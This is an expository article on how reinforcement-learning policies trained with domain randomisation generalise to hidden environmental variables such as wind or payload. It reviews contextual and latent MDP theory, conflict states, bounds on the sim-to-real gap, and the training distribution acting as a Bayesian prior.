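# Training distributions and the generalisation of reinforcement-learning policies to hidden environmental variables

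## Hidden variables, training distributions and what counts as generalising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into actions. Training on real machines is slow and breaks them, so engineers do most of it in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the machine would move. A simulator needs values for gravity, friction, mass and wind, and these never quite match the conditions where the machine ends up. A common remedy is to draw new values for every trial from a distribution that the engineer chooses, without giving those values to the policy. Whether such a policy copes with the conditions it meets afterwards depends partly on definitions, which are easiest to state for a single machine.

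### A drone in a wind it cannot measure

One example is a small four-rotor drone that has to hover at a fixed point. It has sensors for position, velocity and tilt, but not for wind. Many times a second, the policy receives the sensor readings and sets the rotor speeds. The simulator then computes the drone's movement and gives a reward, which is larger the closer the drone stays to the point. An *episode* is one flight, which ends after thirty seconds or when the drone crashes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted slightly, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

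Suppose the wind keeps one speed and direction throughout an episode and changes only between episodes. The wind is then part of the *context*, the values of the environment's parameters that shape how the world responds to actions. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives joint friction in a robot, different payloads and the wind around a helicopter as further examples. A context is *hidden* when the policy does not receive it as an input. This matters for the drone because rotor speeds that hold it in place in still air let it drift in a breeze. To stay in place, it has to lean into the wind, and the right lean depends on the wind's speed and direction, which the policy does not receive.

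A policy isn't given the value of a hidden variable, but its observations can still carry information about it. For example, the tilt and motor commands of a hovering multirotor carry information about the wind. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) builds on this fact, and researchers have used hovering drones as wind sensors in atmospheric field campaigns. A policy that reads the tilt sensor therefore gets partial information about the wind with every reading.

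An agent's current position can reveal a lot about a hidden variable. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) put an agent on a small grid where a hidden wind displaces it after each move, and ran 5,000 episodes of random actions. They then measured how much knowing the wind improved a prediction of the next position from the current one. With all interior positions and all winds weighted evenly, the gain was 0.87 nats (a unit of information). With positions weighted by how often the agent reached them under each wind, it was only 0.08. Part of the drop occurred because a wind has no visible effect when it pushes the agent against a wall. Most of it occurred because the wind had already moved the agent to positions that indicated which wind was blowing. When the experimenters moved the agent to a random cell every two steps, the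 gain rose back to 0.72. These figures measure prediction under random actions, not the returns of trained policies, but a benchmark can evidently randomise a wind and leave very little of it hidden.

### The formal model

An ordinary *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities T for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. A *contextual* Markov decision process is a family of these, one for each context c, with the states and actions in common:

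```
M(c) = ( S, A, T(s' | s, a, c), R(s, a, c), ρ(s | c) ),    c ~ p
```

At the start of an episode, the simulator draws c from the distribution p and a starting state from ρ. It then steps forward with T at that value of c until the episode ends. In the drone's case, c is the wind vector, and only T depends on it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead includes the context in the state, as a component that stays fixed within an episode. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the survey's description makes it clear that a policy that receives everything except c faces a partially observed problem, where memory can help.

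Some real contexts change over time. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from those that the agent's behaviour changes, such as battery charge. The standard model covers the first kind well but only approximates the second.

Policies differ in the information they can use. A *memoryless* policy chooses its action using only the current observation. A *history-dependent* policy also uses past observations and actions, so it can infer the context. For example, if the drone has slid east for a second under commands that would have held it still in calm air, the policy can infer that the wind is blowing from the west. An *oracle* policy receives c itself. It usually can't be deployed and is used for comparison.

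A memoryless policy can use feedback to partly compensate for a hidden variable without inferring its value. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes training in which gravity varies between simulated flights, as a stand-in for errors in mass, thrust coefficients and battery voltage. The policy has to correct its thrust from the velocity it observes. If the drone is sinking, it needs more thrust, whatever the cause.

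Now write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Training on random contexts maximises an average of these:

```
J(π; p_train) = average of J(π, c) over c ~ p_train
```

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, identify this outer average as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Theorists also treat the random draw as a latent process. The engineer cares about the same average under another distribution, p_test. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) defines *zero-shot transfer* as moving the policy from the training distribution to p_test with no further training. This still allows a history-dependent policy to adjust to the wind during a flight, because its weights don't change.

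The *sim-to-real gap* is how much worse a simulator-trained policy performs in the real world than the best policy for the real system. Contexts explain only part of this gap. Muratore and colleagues point out that simulators also omit some physical phenomena, and no choice of p_train can vary a parameter that the simulator lacks.

### Choosing the training distribution

*Domain randomisation* means drawing a new context at random for each training episode, usually without giving the policy direct access to it. The term does not specify where the distribution of contexts comes from. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats the careful selection of training data in simulation, which can be done in several ways, as its own category of method.

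The simplest training distribution is a range set by hand. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust coefficients and inertia uniformly within 10 per cent of their nominal values and applies a random force of up to a tenth of the vehicle's weight. The range can also be based on measurements. *GustPilot* (2026), which flies a small drone through a gate in the jet of a fan, uses a range of simulated wind chosen to cover and slightly exceed the disturbance measured from the real fan. Muratore and colleagues observe that the vast majority of methods give each parameter its own independent distribution. This is simple, but it cannot represent relationships between parameters, such as a heavier payload also changing the drone's inertia.

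Engineers can also fit the distribution to real data, and *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two methods for doing this. SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated trajectories match recorded real ones, and needs no measure of reward on the real robot. BayRn adjusts it according to the policy's return on the real robot, which is closer to what the engineer wants but requires running the policy on that robot.

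A third approach replaces the range with a selected set of contexts. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) build this set by repeatedly halving the range. The smallest set contains only the midpoint, the next adds the two ends, and the next adds the points halfway between. From three contexts upward, adding contexts makes the set denser without widening its range, so an experimenter can separate the effect of more contexts from that of a wider range.

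The distribution can also change as the policy learns, which makes it a *curriculum*. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, used in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, widens each parameter's range when the policy performs well enough. Mráz and Biedenkapp vary the context within each training episode, for example along a sine wave, but test in fixed contexts.

A *curated distribution* is any training distribution chosen on purpose in one of these ways. The approaches can be combined. For example, a curriculum can start from a hand-set range and end at a fitted distribution. Some researchers don't optimise average performance and instead train against an adversary that picks the worst disturbance it can. Biedenkapp judges that this can limit the worst outcomes, but with conservative behaviour and lower average performance.

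### Choosing what to withhold

The simulator has the true context at every step, so hiding it is a choice. Kirk and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that the context will not be observable at test time, so a policy that conditions on it may be useless. But when papers describe their methods, "hidden" can mean quite different arrangements.

One choice is what to withhold. An engineer may hide the wind and reveal the payload, or pass on a noisy reading of either.

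A variable can also be hidden from one part of the learner but not another. Many algorithms train two networks together, the policy and a *value estimator* (also known as a critic), which predicts the return from the present state. The algorithm compares what happened with the prediction and reinforces actions that did better than predicted. If the estimator has no access to the wind, the algorithm may penalise an action for a poor return that a gale caused. Giving the estimator the wind removes that noise from the training signal and has no drawback in use, because only the policy is deployed. In a version of this split, the fall-recovery drone's policy receives noisy observations while its value estimator receives clean ones. Information that is available in training but not in use is called *privileged information*.

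Methods also differ in when the context is available. Ordinary domain randomisation withholds it from the policy during both training and deployment, while an oracle policy receives it in both. Other methods reveal the context during training, to the value estimator or to a teacher policy, but deploy a policy that does not receive it. A finding that "hiding the context hurts" could come from comparing any two of these setups.

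### Tests inside and outside the range

An *in-range* test uses contexts from within the range that training covered, and an *out-of-range* test uses contexts from beyond it. Current studies often report both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows the now-standard protocol of twenty training contexts, twenty in-range contexts and twenty out-of-range contexts, with ten episodes in each. Mráz and Biedenkapp split the out-of-range contexts into those below the training minimum and those above the maximum. In their main experiment, balancing a pole on a cart, they varied the pole's length because very short and very long poles are both hard to balance. They note that with gravity or motor force, typically only one extreme is difficult. An out-of-range test can therefore be easier than training, in which case a good score is little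 evidence that the policy generalises.

When more than one parameter varies, a policy can be tested within the training range of each parameter and still face a combination it never trained on. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is then interpolation. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines two values that the policy has met separately but never together, which they call *combinatorial interpolation*. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is *extrapolation*. Their formal definition of combinatorial interpolation, which uses the convex hull of the training contexts, is narrower than their example, because the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside that hull.

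If training draws endlessly from a continuous range, testing on new draws from that range largely repeats the training measurement, and success shows little more than that the policy has not memorised its training environments. Extrapolation is harder. Kirk and colleagues expect little from standard methods there, since nothing makes a policy respond correctly to values outside the range it was trained on. They think extrapolation takes something extra, such as prior knowledge built into the method or adaptation during use. Their survey also shows that benchmarks offered limited means of testing generalisation to hidden variables. Of the 55 benchmark environments they catalogued, 19 varied the dynamics, and one varied only the dynamics.

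### Three scores that disagree

Suppose a drone carries a heavy payload on half its flights and no payload on the other half, and three policies earn the invented returns below. The top row shows the best possible return in each context.

| Policy | No payload | Heavy payload | Average return | Worst return | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each context | 100 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
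| Tuned to light loads | 98 | 10 | 54 | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Compromise | 80 | 26 | 53 | 26 | 17 | 20 |
| Cautious | 66 | 38 | 52 | 38 | 18 | 34 |

On average return the policy tuned to light loads wins. On *worst-case return*, the return in the context where the policy does worst, it comes last and the cautious policy wins. The gap columns subtract each return from the best possible one in the same context. Benjamins and colleagues define the average of these differences as the *optimality gap*:

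```
gap(π; p) = average of [ best J in c − J(π, c) ] over c ~ p
```

When all policies are tested on the same contexts in the same proportions, the average optimality gap ranks them in the same order as average return, because the best possible returns are the same for every policy. The two rankings can differ when the tests differ. For example, a return of 35 with heavy payloads only, where the best possible return is 40, is a better performance than a return of 54 on the mixture, where the best possible return is 70. Ranking policies by their largest gap in any single context can give a different order from the other measures, and here it puts the compromise policy first. Rescaling the returns can also change the ranking. If each return is expressed as a percentage of the best possible return in its context, the averages become 61.5%, 72.5% and 80.5%, and the cautious policy moves from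 last place to first.

The top row is seldom known in practice, so Benjamins and colleagues approximate it by training a separate specialist policy on each context. If a specialist falls short of the true optimum, the measured gap is too small. The estimate also depends on how many contexts get a specialist.

The optimality gap is easy to confuse with the *generalisation gap*, which is the return on training contexts minus the return on test contexts. A policy that acts at random has a generalisation gap of about zero, as Kirk and colleagues warn, but its optimality gap would be very large.

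### Where the question came from

One of the field's early test cases was a simulated helicopter that had to hover in an unknown wind, which varied from run to run. *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Helicopter Control* (2009) describes Koppejan and Whiteson's winning entry in a 2008 competition on this task. The organisers drew the wind velocity along each of two horizontal axes uniformly between −5 and 5 metres per second. They gave entrants ten sample winds for practice and judged them on fifteen new ones, with 1,000 episodes in each.

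The winners evolved a separate neural network for each practice wind. In every new wind, they flew all ten networks once and used the best one for the remaining 990 episodes. This was not zero-shot transfer, since the entry used trial flights in the test wind to choose its policy. They also tested each network in the other practice winds. None of the multi-layer networks crashed, but their performance dropped by an order of magnitude.

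The 2009 competition replaced the steady wind with one that rose and fell during the flight. Their new entry had the best score in 19 of 20 test runs but finished second because it crashed in the other, and the penalty for a crash outweighed its other scores.

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned against developing an algorithm on one simulated environment and reporting its score on the same one, a common practice at the time. With unlimited practice data, researchers could tune an algorithm until it fitted only that environment. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" that merely contains the best solution to a familiar benchmark beats every competitor that actually learns. Whiteson and colleagues recommended testing on many environments drawn from a distribution.

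They saw that this reduced the difficulty but also shifted some of it to the choice of distribution. The designer of a helicopter controller has limited information about typical winds, so the chosen distribution only approximates the true one, and a controller can excel on the approximation but fail on the true distribution. For that case they proposed keeping the test distribution secret from the designer, which works in a competition with a neutral referee but is hard to arrange elsewhere.

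Domain randomisation became popular from about 2017. That year, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomised the dynamics for a robot arm that pushed an object. Kirk and colleagues credit these two papers, and one by Sadeghi and Levine, with introducing the idea. Muratore and colleagues trace it back to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Muratore and colleagues say the later methods differ because they change the simulator's parameters directly.

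The question of whether such training prepares a policy for hidden conditions has since gathered a large literature, much of which answers only a part of it. It helps to take it as four questions:

1. **Does variation help?** The relevant comparison is between a policy trained in one context and a policy trained in many, on the same tests.
2. **Does the choice of distribution matter?** Here both policies train on varied contexts, for equally long, and only the distribution differs.
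3. **Does withholding the context help or hurt?** The distribution stays the same and only the inputs change. Smirnov and colleagues' grid is a caution for anyone who finds no difference, because the observations may have given the context away.
4. **How far outside the training range does any gain reach?** An in-range score cannot settle this, however high it is. It takes tests at increasing distances beyond the range, in a direction that makes the task harder.

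## Theory of policies that cannot see the hidden variable

A policy that does not receive the wind or the payload as an input can fall short for two reasons. There may be no single rule that suits every context, or training may fail to find one that exists. Theorists have proved results about both, mostly for abstract environments with discrete states and actions.

### Conflict states

Benjamins and colleagues start with memoryless policies and two contexts. They show that either one such policy is optimal in both contexts or there is at least one *conflict state*, which can occur in both and requires a different action in each.

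The example has three contexts. From a starting state, the agent chooses action a0 or a1 and lands in state S1 or S2. In the first context, a0 leads to S1, where the reward is 10. In the second, a0 leads to S2, where the reward is 1. In the third, a0 leads to S1 again, but the reward there is only 1. The table's entries for a1 are filled in by assuming that a1 always leads to the other state and earns the other reward.

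| Context | Result of a0 | Result of a1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | S1, reward 10 | S2, reward 1 |
| Second | S2, reward 1 | S1, reward 10 |
| Third | S1, reward 1 | S2, reward 10 |

The starting state is a conflict state, since a0 is right in the first context and wrong in the other two. If the contexts are equally likely, a policy that always chooses a0 earns 4 on average, one that always chooses a1 earns 7, and an oracle policy earns 10. Choosing between a0 and a1 by coin toss earns 5.5 on average in every context, which is the highest worst-case return available but less than the 7 that a1 earns on average. No memoryless policy can bring the optimality gap below 3.

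The proof starts with a policy that is optimal in the first of two contexts and defined on the states the agent can reach there. A conflict state is one of these states that can also occur in the second context, where the policy's action is wrong. If there are no conflict states, the policy acts optimally wherever the contexts overlap, and adding the best action for each state that occurs only in the second context makes it optimal in both. Benjamins and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context.

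This result does not quantify the loss. Benjamins and colleagues expect the gap to grow as the distribution of contexts widens and as the dynamics become more sensitive to the context, but they do not prove it. They also note an exception: a single policy can do well everywhere without meeting a conflict when the observations reveal the context. This might happen on the windy grid of Smirnov and colleagues, where the agent's position revealed much about the wind. Benjamins and colleagues don't consider this a reliable way to avoid conflicts.

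A hidden context can also distort recorded data. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) studies a learner that cannot see the context but has records from a demonstrator that could. In the three-state example, the demonstrator would choose a0 in the first context and a1 in the others, and get a reward of 10 every time. If the records omit the contexts, both actions appear to yield 10, although for the learner a0 averages 4 and a1 averages 7. The records still place upper and lower limits on the true averages, which Zhang and Zavlanos use to speed up the learner's own trial and error without biasing the result.

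### What memory adds

Now suppose the agent faces the same choice H times in one episode, while the context stays fixed. The best memoryless policy loses 3 per round on average, or 3H in total. A history-dependent policy can try a1 once, then repeat it if the reward is 10 and switch to a0 otherwise. This policy loses 9 in the first context and nothing in the other two, so its average total loss is 3 for any H.

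Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, built a theory of domain randomisation around this difference. They model training as a *latent Markov decision process*. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws one of M candidate worlds, each with its own context, and keeps the draw secret. The agent then acts for H steps, the *horizon*. Training looks for the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the M worlds, all equally likely. With J for expected return, as before, and m for a world:

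```
π_DR = the history-dependent policy that maximises (1/M) · Σ J(π, m)

Gap(π) = best J in the real world − J(π, real world)
```

The second line is the sim-to-real gap. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed H. If the gap grows in proportion to H, the policy keeps losing reward at the same rate for the whole episode, but if it grows more slowly, the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

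### From one good policy to the trained policy

It is hard to analyse π_DR directly, because all that is known about it is that its average return is the highest possible. Chen and colleagues therefore design another policy by hand, which they can analyse, and compare the two. Suppose the hand-designed policy loses at most C in every world, relative to the best policy for that world. Then π_DR loses at most MC in any world. The proof takes two lines:

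```
average loss of π_DR  ≤  average loss of the hand-designed policy  ≤  C

loss of π_DR in one world  ≤  its total loss over all M worlds  ≤  M · C
```

The first line holds because π_DR has the highest average return and therefore the lowest average loss. The second holds because no loss is negative, so one world's loss cannot exceed the total.

The factor M arises because training optimises an average over worlds. A policy that loses 1 in each of ten worlds has the same average loss as a policy that loses 10 in one world and nothing in the other nine. Training therefore does not favour either policy, and the real world may be the one where the second policy loses 10. For a continuous range of worlds, a fourth theorem replaces 1/M with the probability of drawing a world close to the real one.

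### How the gap grows with the horizon

The remaining task is to design a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within D steps on average, where D is the world's *diameter*.

The first case is worlds that the agent can tell apart. For any two of them, there is at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. The hand-designed policy starts with a list of M candidate worlds. It picks two and finds the state and action where their predictions differ most. Because it does not know how the world works, it tries to reach that state by following each candidate world's best route in turn, for 2D steps each. It tries the action there repeatedly, then removes whichever of the two worlds explains the results less well.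 After at most M − 1 rounds one world remains, and the policy acts optimally for that world until the episode ends.

This method fails when the worlds may be almost identical, because the agent might never collect enough evidence to tell them apart. Under a different policy, the agent starts by assuming it is in the most favourable world, the one where the best policy earns the highest long-run reward. It follows the best policy for that world until the observed transitions differ too much from the predicted ones, then rules that world out and assumes the next most favourable. The agent keeps assuming a wrong world only while that world's predictions roughly hold. During that time it earns about as much as it would in the assumed world, which is at least as much as the best policy earns in the real one. The agent therefore does well without having to identify the real world.

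Multiplying the losses of these two policies by M gives the first two results below. S is the number of states, O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times".

```
M distinguishable worlds:    Gap(π_DR) = O( D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ )

any M worlds:                Gap(π_DR) = O( D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ) )

hardest set of M worlds:     Gap(π) = Ω( √( D · M · H ) )   for every policy π
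```

In the first case, the gap grows *polylogarithmically* with the horizon H, as a power of log H. Almost all of the loss occurs while the agent is working out which world it is in. In the second case, the gap grows roughly with the square root of H, so an episode four times as long has about twice the total loss and half the loss per step.

The third result shows that no policy can avoid square-root growth in general, however it is trained. For example, an agent may face a row of M slot machines, where in each world a different machine pays out slightly more often than the rest. The agent has to find that machine by playing, which takes most of the episode if the advantage is small enough. The second and third results depend on H in the same way, apart from logarithms, but differ by a factor of M√D.

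Chen and colleagues attribute the slow growth to randomisation and memory together. Randomisation is needed because training would otherwise leave out some of the worlds. The policy also needs memory so that it can use what has happened so far to adjust to the world it is in. In the worst case, the loss of a policy without memory grows at a constant rate.

### When mistakes are permanent

The assumption that the agent can always recover rules out crashes. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues that drops this assumption, the agent starts by choosing one of M actions. In world m, action m leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and every other action leads to a state that gives none. The agent can never leave either state. All the worlds look the same until it has chosen, so it can only guess. With ten worlds, it guesses wrong nine times in ten and then loses almost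 all of the return.

A drone that crashes in its first second because it leaned the wrong way has much the same problem. Memory doesn't help, because the evidence arrives too late to use. No other way of training a policy without the context would do better than domain randomisation here.

However, the lemma that gives the bound of MC does not require the agent to be able to recover. If some cautious policy can keep the drone in the air in every candidate wind while identifying the actual one, its C is modest and the bound still applies. The danger is in tasks where the agent must commit before it can learn anything.

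### Testing the assumptions

The theorems for a finite set of worlds assume that one of those worlds exactly matches the real one. This is a strong assumption, because simulators omit some physical effects altogether. The simulation lemma, a classical result, allows for small errors. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves a version for episodes whose rewards add up to at most 1. If two worlds have the same rewards and their next-state probabilities never differ by more than ξ, a policy's returns in them differ by at most ξH.

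Suppose a drone makes fifty decisions a second for thirty seconds, or 1,500 in all. The lemma guarantees a difference below a tenth of the maximum return only if ξ is below 1 in 15,000. It covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the same way, but a policy that reacts to feedback will often correct some of the errors. The theory deals mainly with unknown parameter values and gives little protection against missing physics.

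Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible policy, but their lemma can be adapted to imperfect training. If the trained policy's average return is ε below the best possible, the same argument bounds its loss in the real world by M(C + ε). With ten worlds, a small shortfall in training could become ten times as large in the real world.

Finding the best policy is also computationally hard. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds that differ by at least δ for every state and action. It proves that approximating the best achievable return is NP-hard even when the planner has a complete description of these worlds, so no method is fast on every instance unless P = NP.

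The last assumption is a long horizon. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for arbitrary worlds is smaller than H only when H exceeds D²M³. With ten worlds and a diameter of 50 steps, that is 2.5 million steps, or about 14 hours at fifty decisions a second. For a thirty-second flight, the bound therefore does not rule out the policy losing all of its reward. The actual loss may be smaller, because these are upper bounds, and Chen, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in the distinguishable case the dependence on M and δ may be looser than necessary. The results are more useful for identifying what affects the gap than for predicting its size for a particular robot.

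### How long it takes to tell worlds apart

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues give a more concrete estimate of the time an agent needs to identify its world. An agent that knows the M candidate worlds can watch W − 1 transitions and pick the world that best explains them. When the worlds differ by at least δ everywhere, its chance of picking the wrong one is at most:

```
M · exp( −δ² · (W − 1) / 2 )
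```

With ten worlds and an error rate of 1 per cent, about 56 transitions are enough if δ is 0.5, but the formula requires about 1,380 if δ is 0.1. At fifty decisions a second, these take just over one second and 28 seconds respectively, and 28 seconds is nearly the whole of a thirty-second flight. Halving the difference between worlds quadruples the time needed to identify the world.

The same quantity determines how long episodes must be for an agent to learn such worlds from experience. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, in general, learning a policy within ε of the best from a polynomial number of episodes requires a horizon of order log(M/ε)/δ². They also give an algorithm that succeeds when the horizon is slightly longer.

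*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) showed that, without any guarantee that the worlds differ, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the number of worlds. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends this result to games in which the hidden variable is the opponent's choice among a fixed set of strategies.

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm that handles any latent Markov decision process without needing a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, looks for a memoryless policy on which two of them disagree, and collects new episodes by switching between such policies partway through. With M possible worlds, the analysis has to consider up to 2M − 1 moments of an episode together, because a fixed hidden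 variable is detectable through correlations between events at different times. The problem is tractable only in a relative sense, since even with two worlds the number of episodes in the guarantee grows at least as fast as the eighteenth power of the number of states.

These difficulties apply to a learner that never finds out which world it was in. A simulator can supply that information, and Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues cite earlier work with near-optimal guarantees, for some ranges of the parameters, when the learner receives it at the end of each episode. This supports the use of privileged information in training. The deployed policy may have to act without knowing the context, but learning can be much harder if the training algorithm doesn't know it either.

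All of these results keep the hidden variable fixed during an episode. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) lets it change, but in a simpler type of problem where actions do not affect what the agent faces next. Its bound on the total shortfall after T rounds grows as T to the power 7/8. At that rate, halving the average shortfall per round takes 256 times as many rounds. The proof requires the influence of the initial hidden state to fade exponentially. No result yet shows that 7/8 is the best possible exponent, so a better method may achieve a lower bound.

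### A shared solution that is hard to find

Training can be extremely hard even when one policy is optimal in every context, so conflict states are not the only obstacle. Malik and colleagues prove this for worlds that have very similar rewards and dynamics, and share a policy that earns the best possible return from the starting state in each. The difficulty remains even though each world is easy to solve separately, and the learner can draw any number of new worlds and test any action in any state without travelling there.

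Even so, finding a policy whose average return is within a quarter of the maximum can take a number of tests of order

```
min( A^H, 2^d )
```

where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and fifty steps, the first term is about 10¹⁵.

The proof uses a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. One path is good in all the worlds. Each world also has its own good paths, which a simple greedy search finds quickly, but these don't help the learner find the shared path, so it may have to try nearly every path in the tree. This can happen even when the worlds differ only slightly. In one version, their dynamics are identical and their rewards differ by order 1/H per step. In another, their rewards are identical and their transition probabilities differ by order 1/H. When the differences are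 much smaller than 1/H, the simulation lemma implies that a policy trained in one world works in all of them.

Malik and colleagues also show that the problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. Their algorithm builds a policy one step at a time. At each step it samples some worlds, estimates the value of each action in each world, and keeps the action with the highest average. But this guarantee requires all the worlds to have the same deterministic dynamics and differ only in their rewards, so it does not cover a hidden wind, payload or friction coefficient. The hardness result is also limited, because it relies on a tree built to be difficult. In many physical systems, a small change in an action leads to a small change in the outcome, which a learner can use to improve its policy gradually.

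### What a finite set of training contexts hides

The policies discussed so far cannot observe the context. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that a similar problem arises when a policy can observe the context but has trained on only some of the possible contexts. The policy then does not know how the environment behaves in the unfamiliar ones.

They describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If using maps leads it to the otters less than 95 per cent of the time in new zoos, looking through the windows would have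 been better there, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a type of partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see the full state. Many versions of the environment are consistent with what the agent saw in training. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one of these versions, drawn according to its probability given the training evidence, and the agent isn't told which. If the initial beliefs are sound, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

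The best policy for new contexts therefore generally uses memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to act at random. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which an agent guesses which item of clothing an image shows, losing a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, repeats a wrong first guess forever. Two other policies match it in training but do better on new images. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries the labels in order from most to least likely.

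Memory reduces the average number of mistakes even when there are only two possible labels. Suppose the agent considers one label 64 per cent likely and the other 36 per cent likely. With memory, it tries the likelier label first and then the other, and makes 0.36 mistakes on average. The best memoryless policy chooses labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, about 57 per cent to 43 per cent, and makes 0.96 mistakes on average. A memoryless policy that always picks the likelier label never finishes in the 36 per cent of episodes where the other label is correct.

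This qualifies the conclusion that an optimal policy needs the context. Receiving the wind speed helps only if the policy has learned how to act at that speed, and with few training contexts it may have learned a rule that fails at speeds between or beyond those it trained on. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation may generalise well partly because it also introduces partial observability, though the uncertainty it creates need not match the uncertainty that comes from having few training contexts. They also prove that simply adding randomness to a policy can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each situation.

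Their method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training contexts and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. They tested it on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels in each. It clearly outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. When they cut the training levels in a maze game to 50, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

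## Theory of which training distribution to choose

In most of the theorems above, the candidate worlds are equally likely. The designer can choose other probabilities, and the choice matters because a policy that does not receive the context has to act on a guess about it. The training distribution sets the initial guess, which the policy revises as observations come in.

### The training distribution as a prior belief

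Suppose a history-dependent policy has reached a certain history h of observations and actions. To maximise its average return, it should now take the action that does best on average across all the training episodes that begin with this history. Those episodes come from different contexts, in the proportions

```
share of context c, given history h   ∝   p_train(c) · P(h | c)
```

where P(h | c) is the probability that context c produces those observations in response to those actions. This is Bayes' rule, with the training distribution as the *prior*, the belief before any evidence arrives. A perfectly trained policy therefore acts as Bayesian reasoning would recommend, although the training algorithm never calculates a belief. A curriculum that draws some contexts more often shifts these beliefs too, unless the training method corrects for it.

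A small example shows the size of the effect. A drone faces a wind of strength w along one axis, with negative values for the opposite direction. It takes a single reading of the wind, which has random error with variance 1, and then chooses an action to cancel the wind it estimates. The loss is the squared difference between the true wind and the estimate. In training, w comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v.

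The best policy does not take the reading at face value. It multiplies the reading by a constant k, which pulls the estimate towards zero, the average wind in training:

```
k = v / (v + 1)

expected cost at wind w  =  (1 − k)² · w²  +  k²
```

The first term is the error from pulling the estimate towards zero when the wind is strong, and the second is the error passed on from the sensor. A policy trained on weak winds (v = 1) multiplies the sensor reading by 0.5, while one trained on a wider spread (v = 9) multiplies it by 0.9. A memoryless policy no longer has the reading when it acts, so the best it can do is act as if there were no wind.

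| Policy | k | Cost at w = 0 | Cost at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Narrow training, v = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Wide training, v = 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The policy trained on the wide distribution does better when the wind is stronger than about 1.53 in either direction. About 87 per cent of the winds in the narrow distribution are weaker than that, so the narrow policy is the right one if the designer's guess about the weather is correct.

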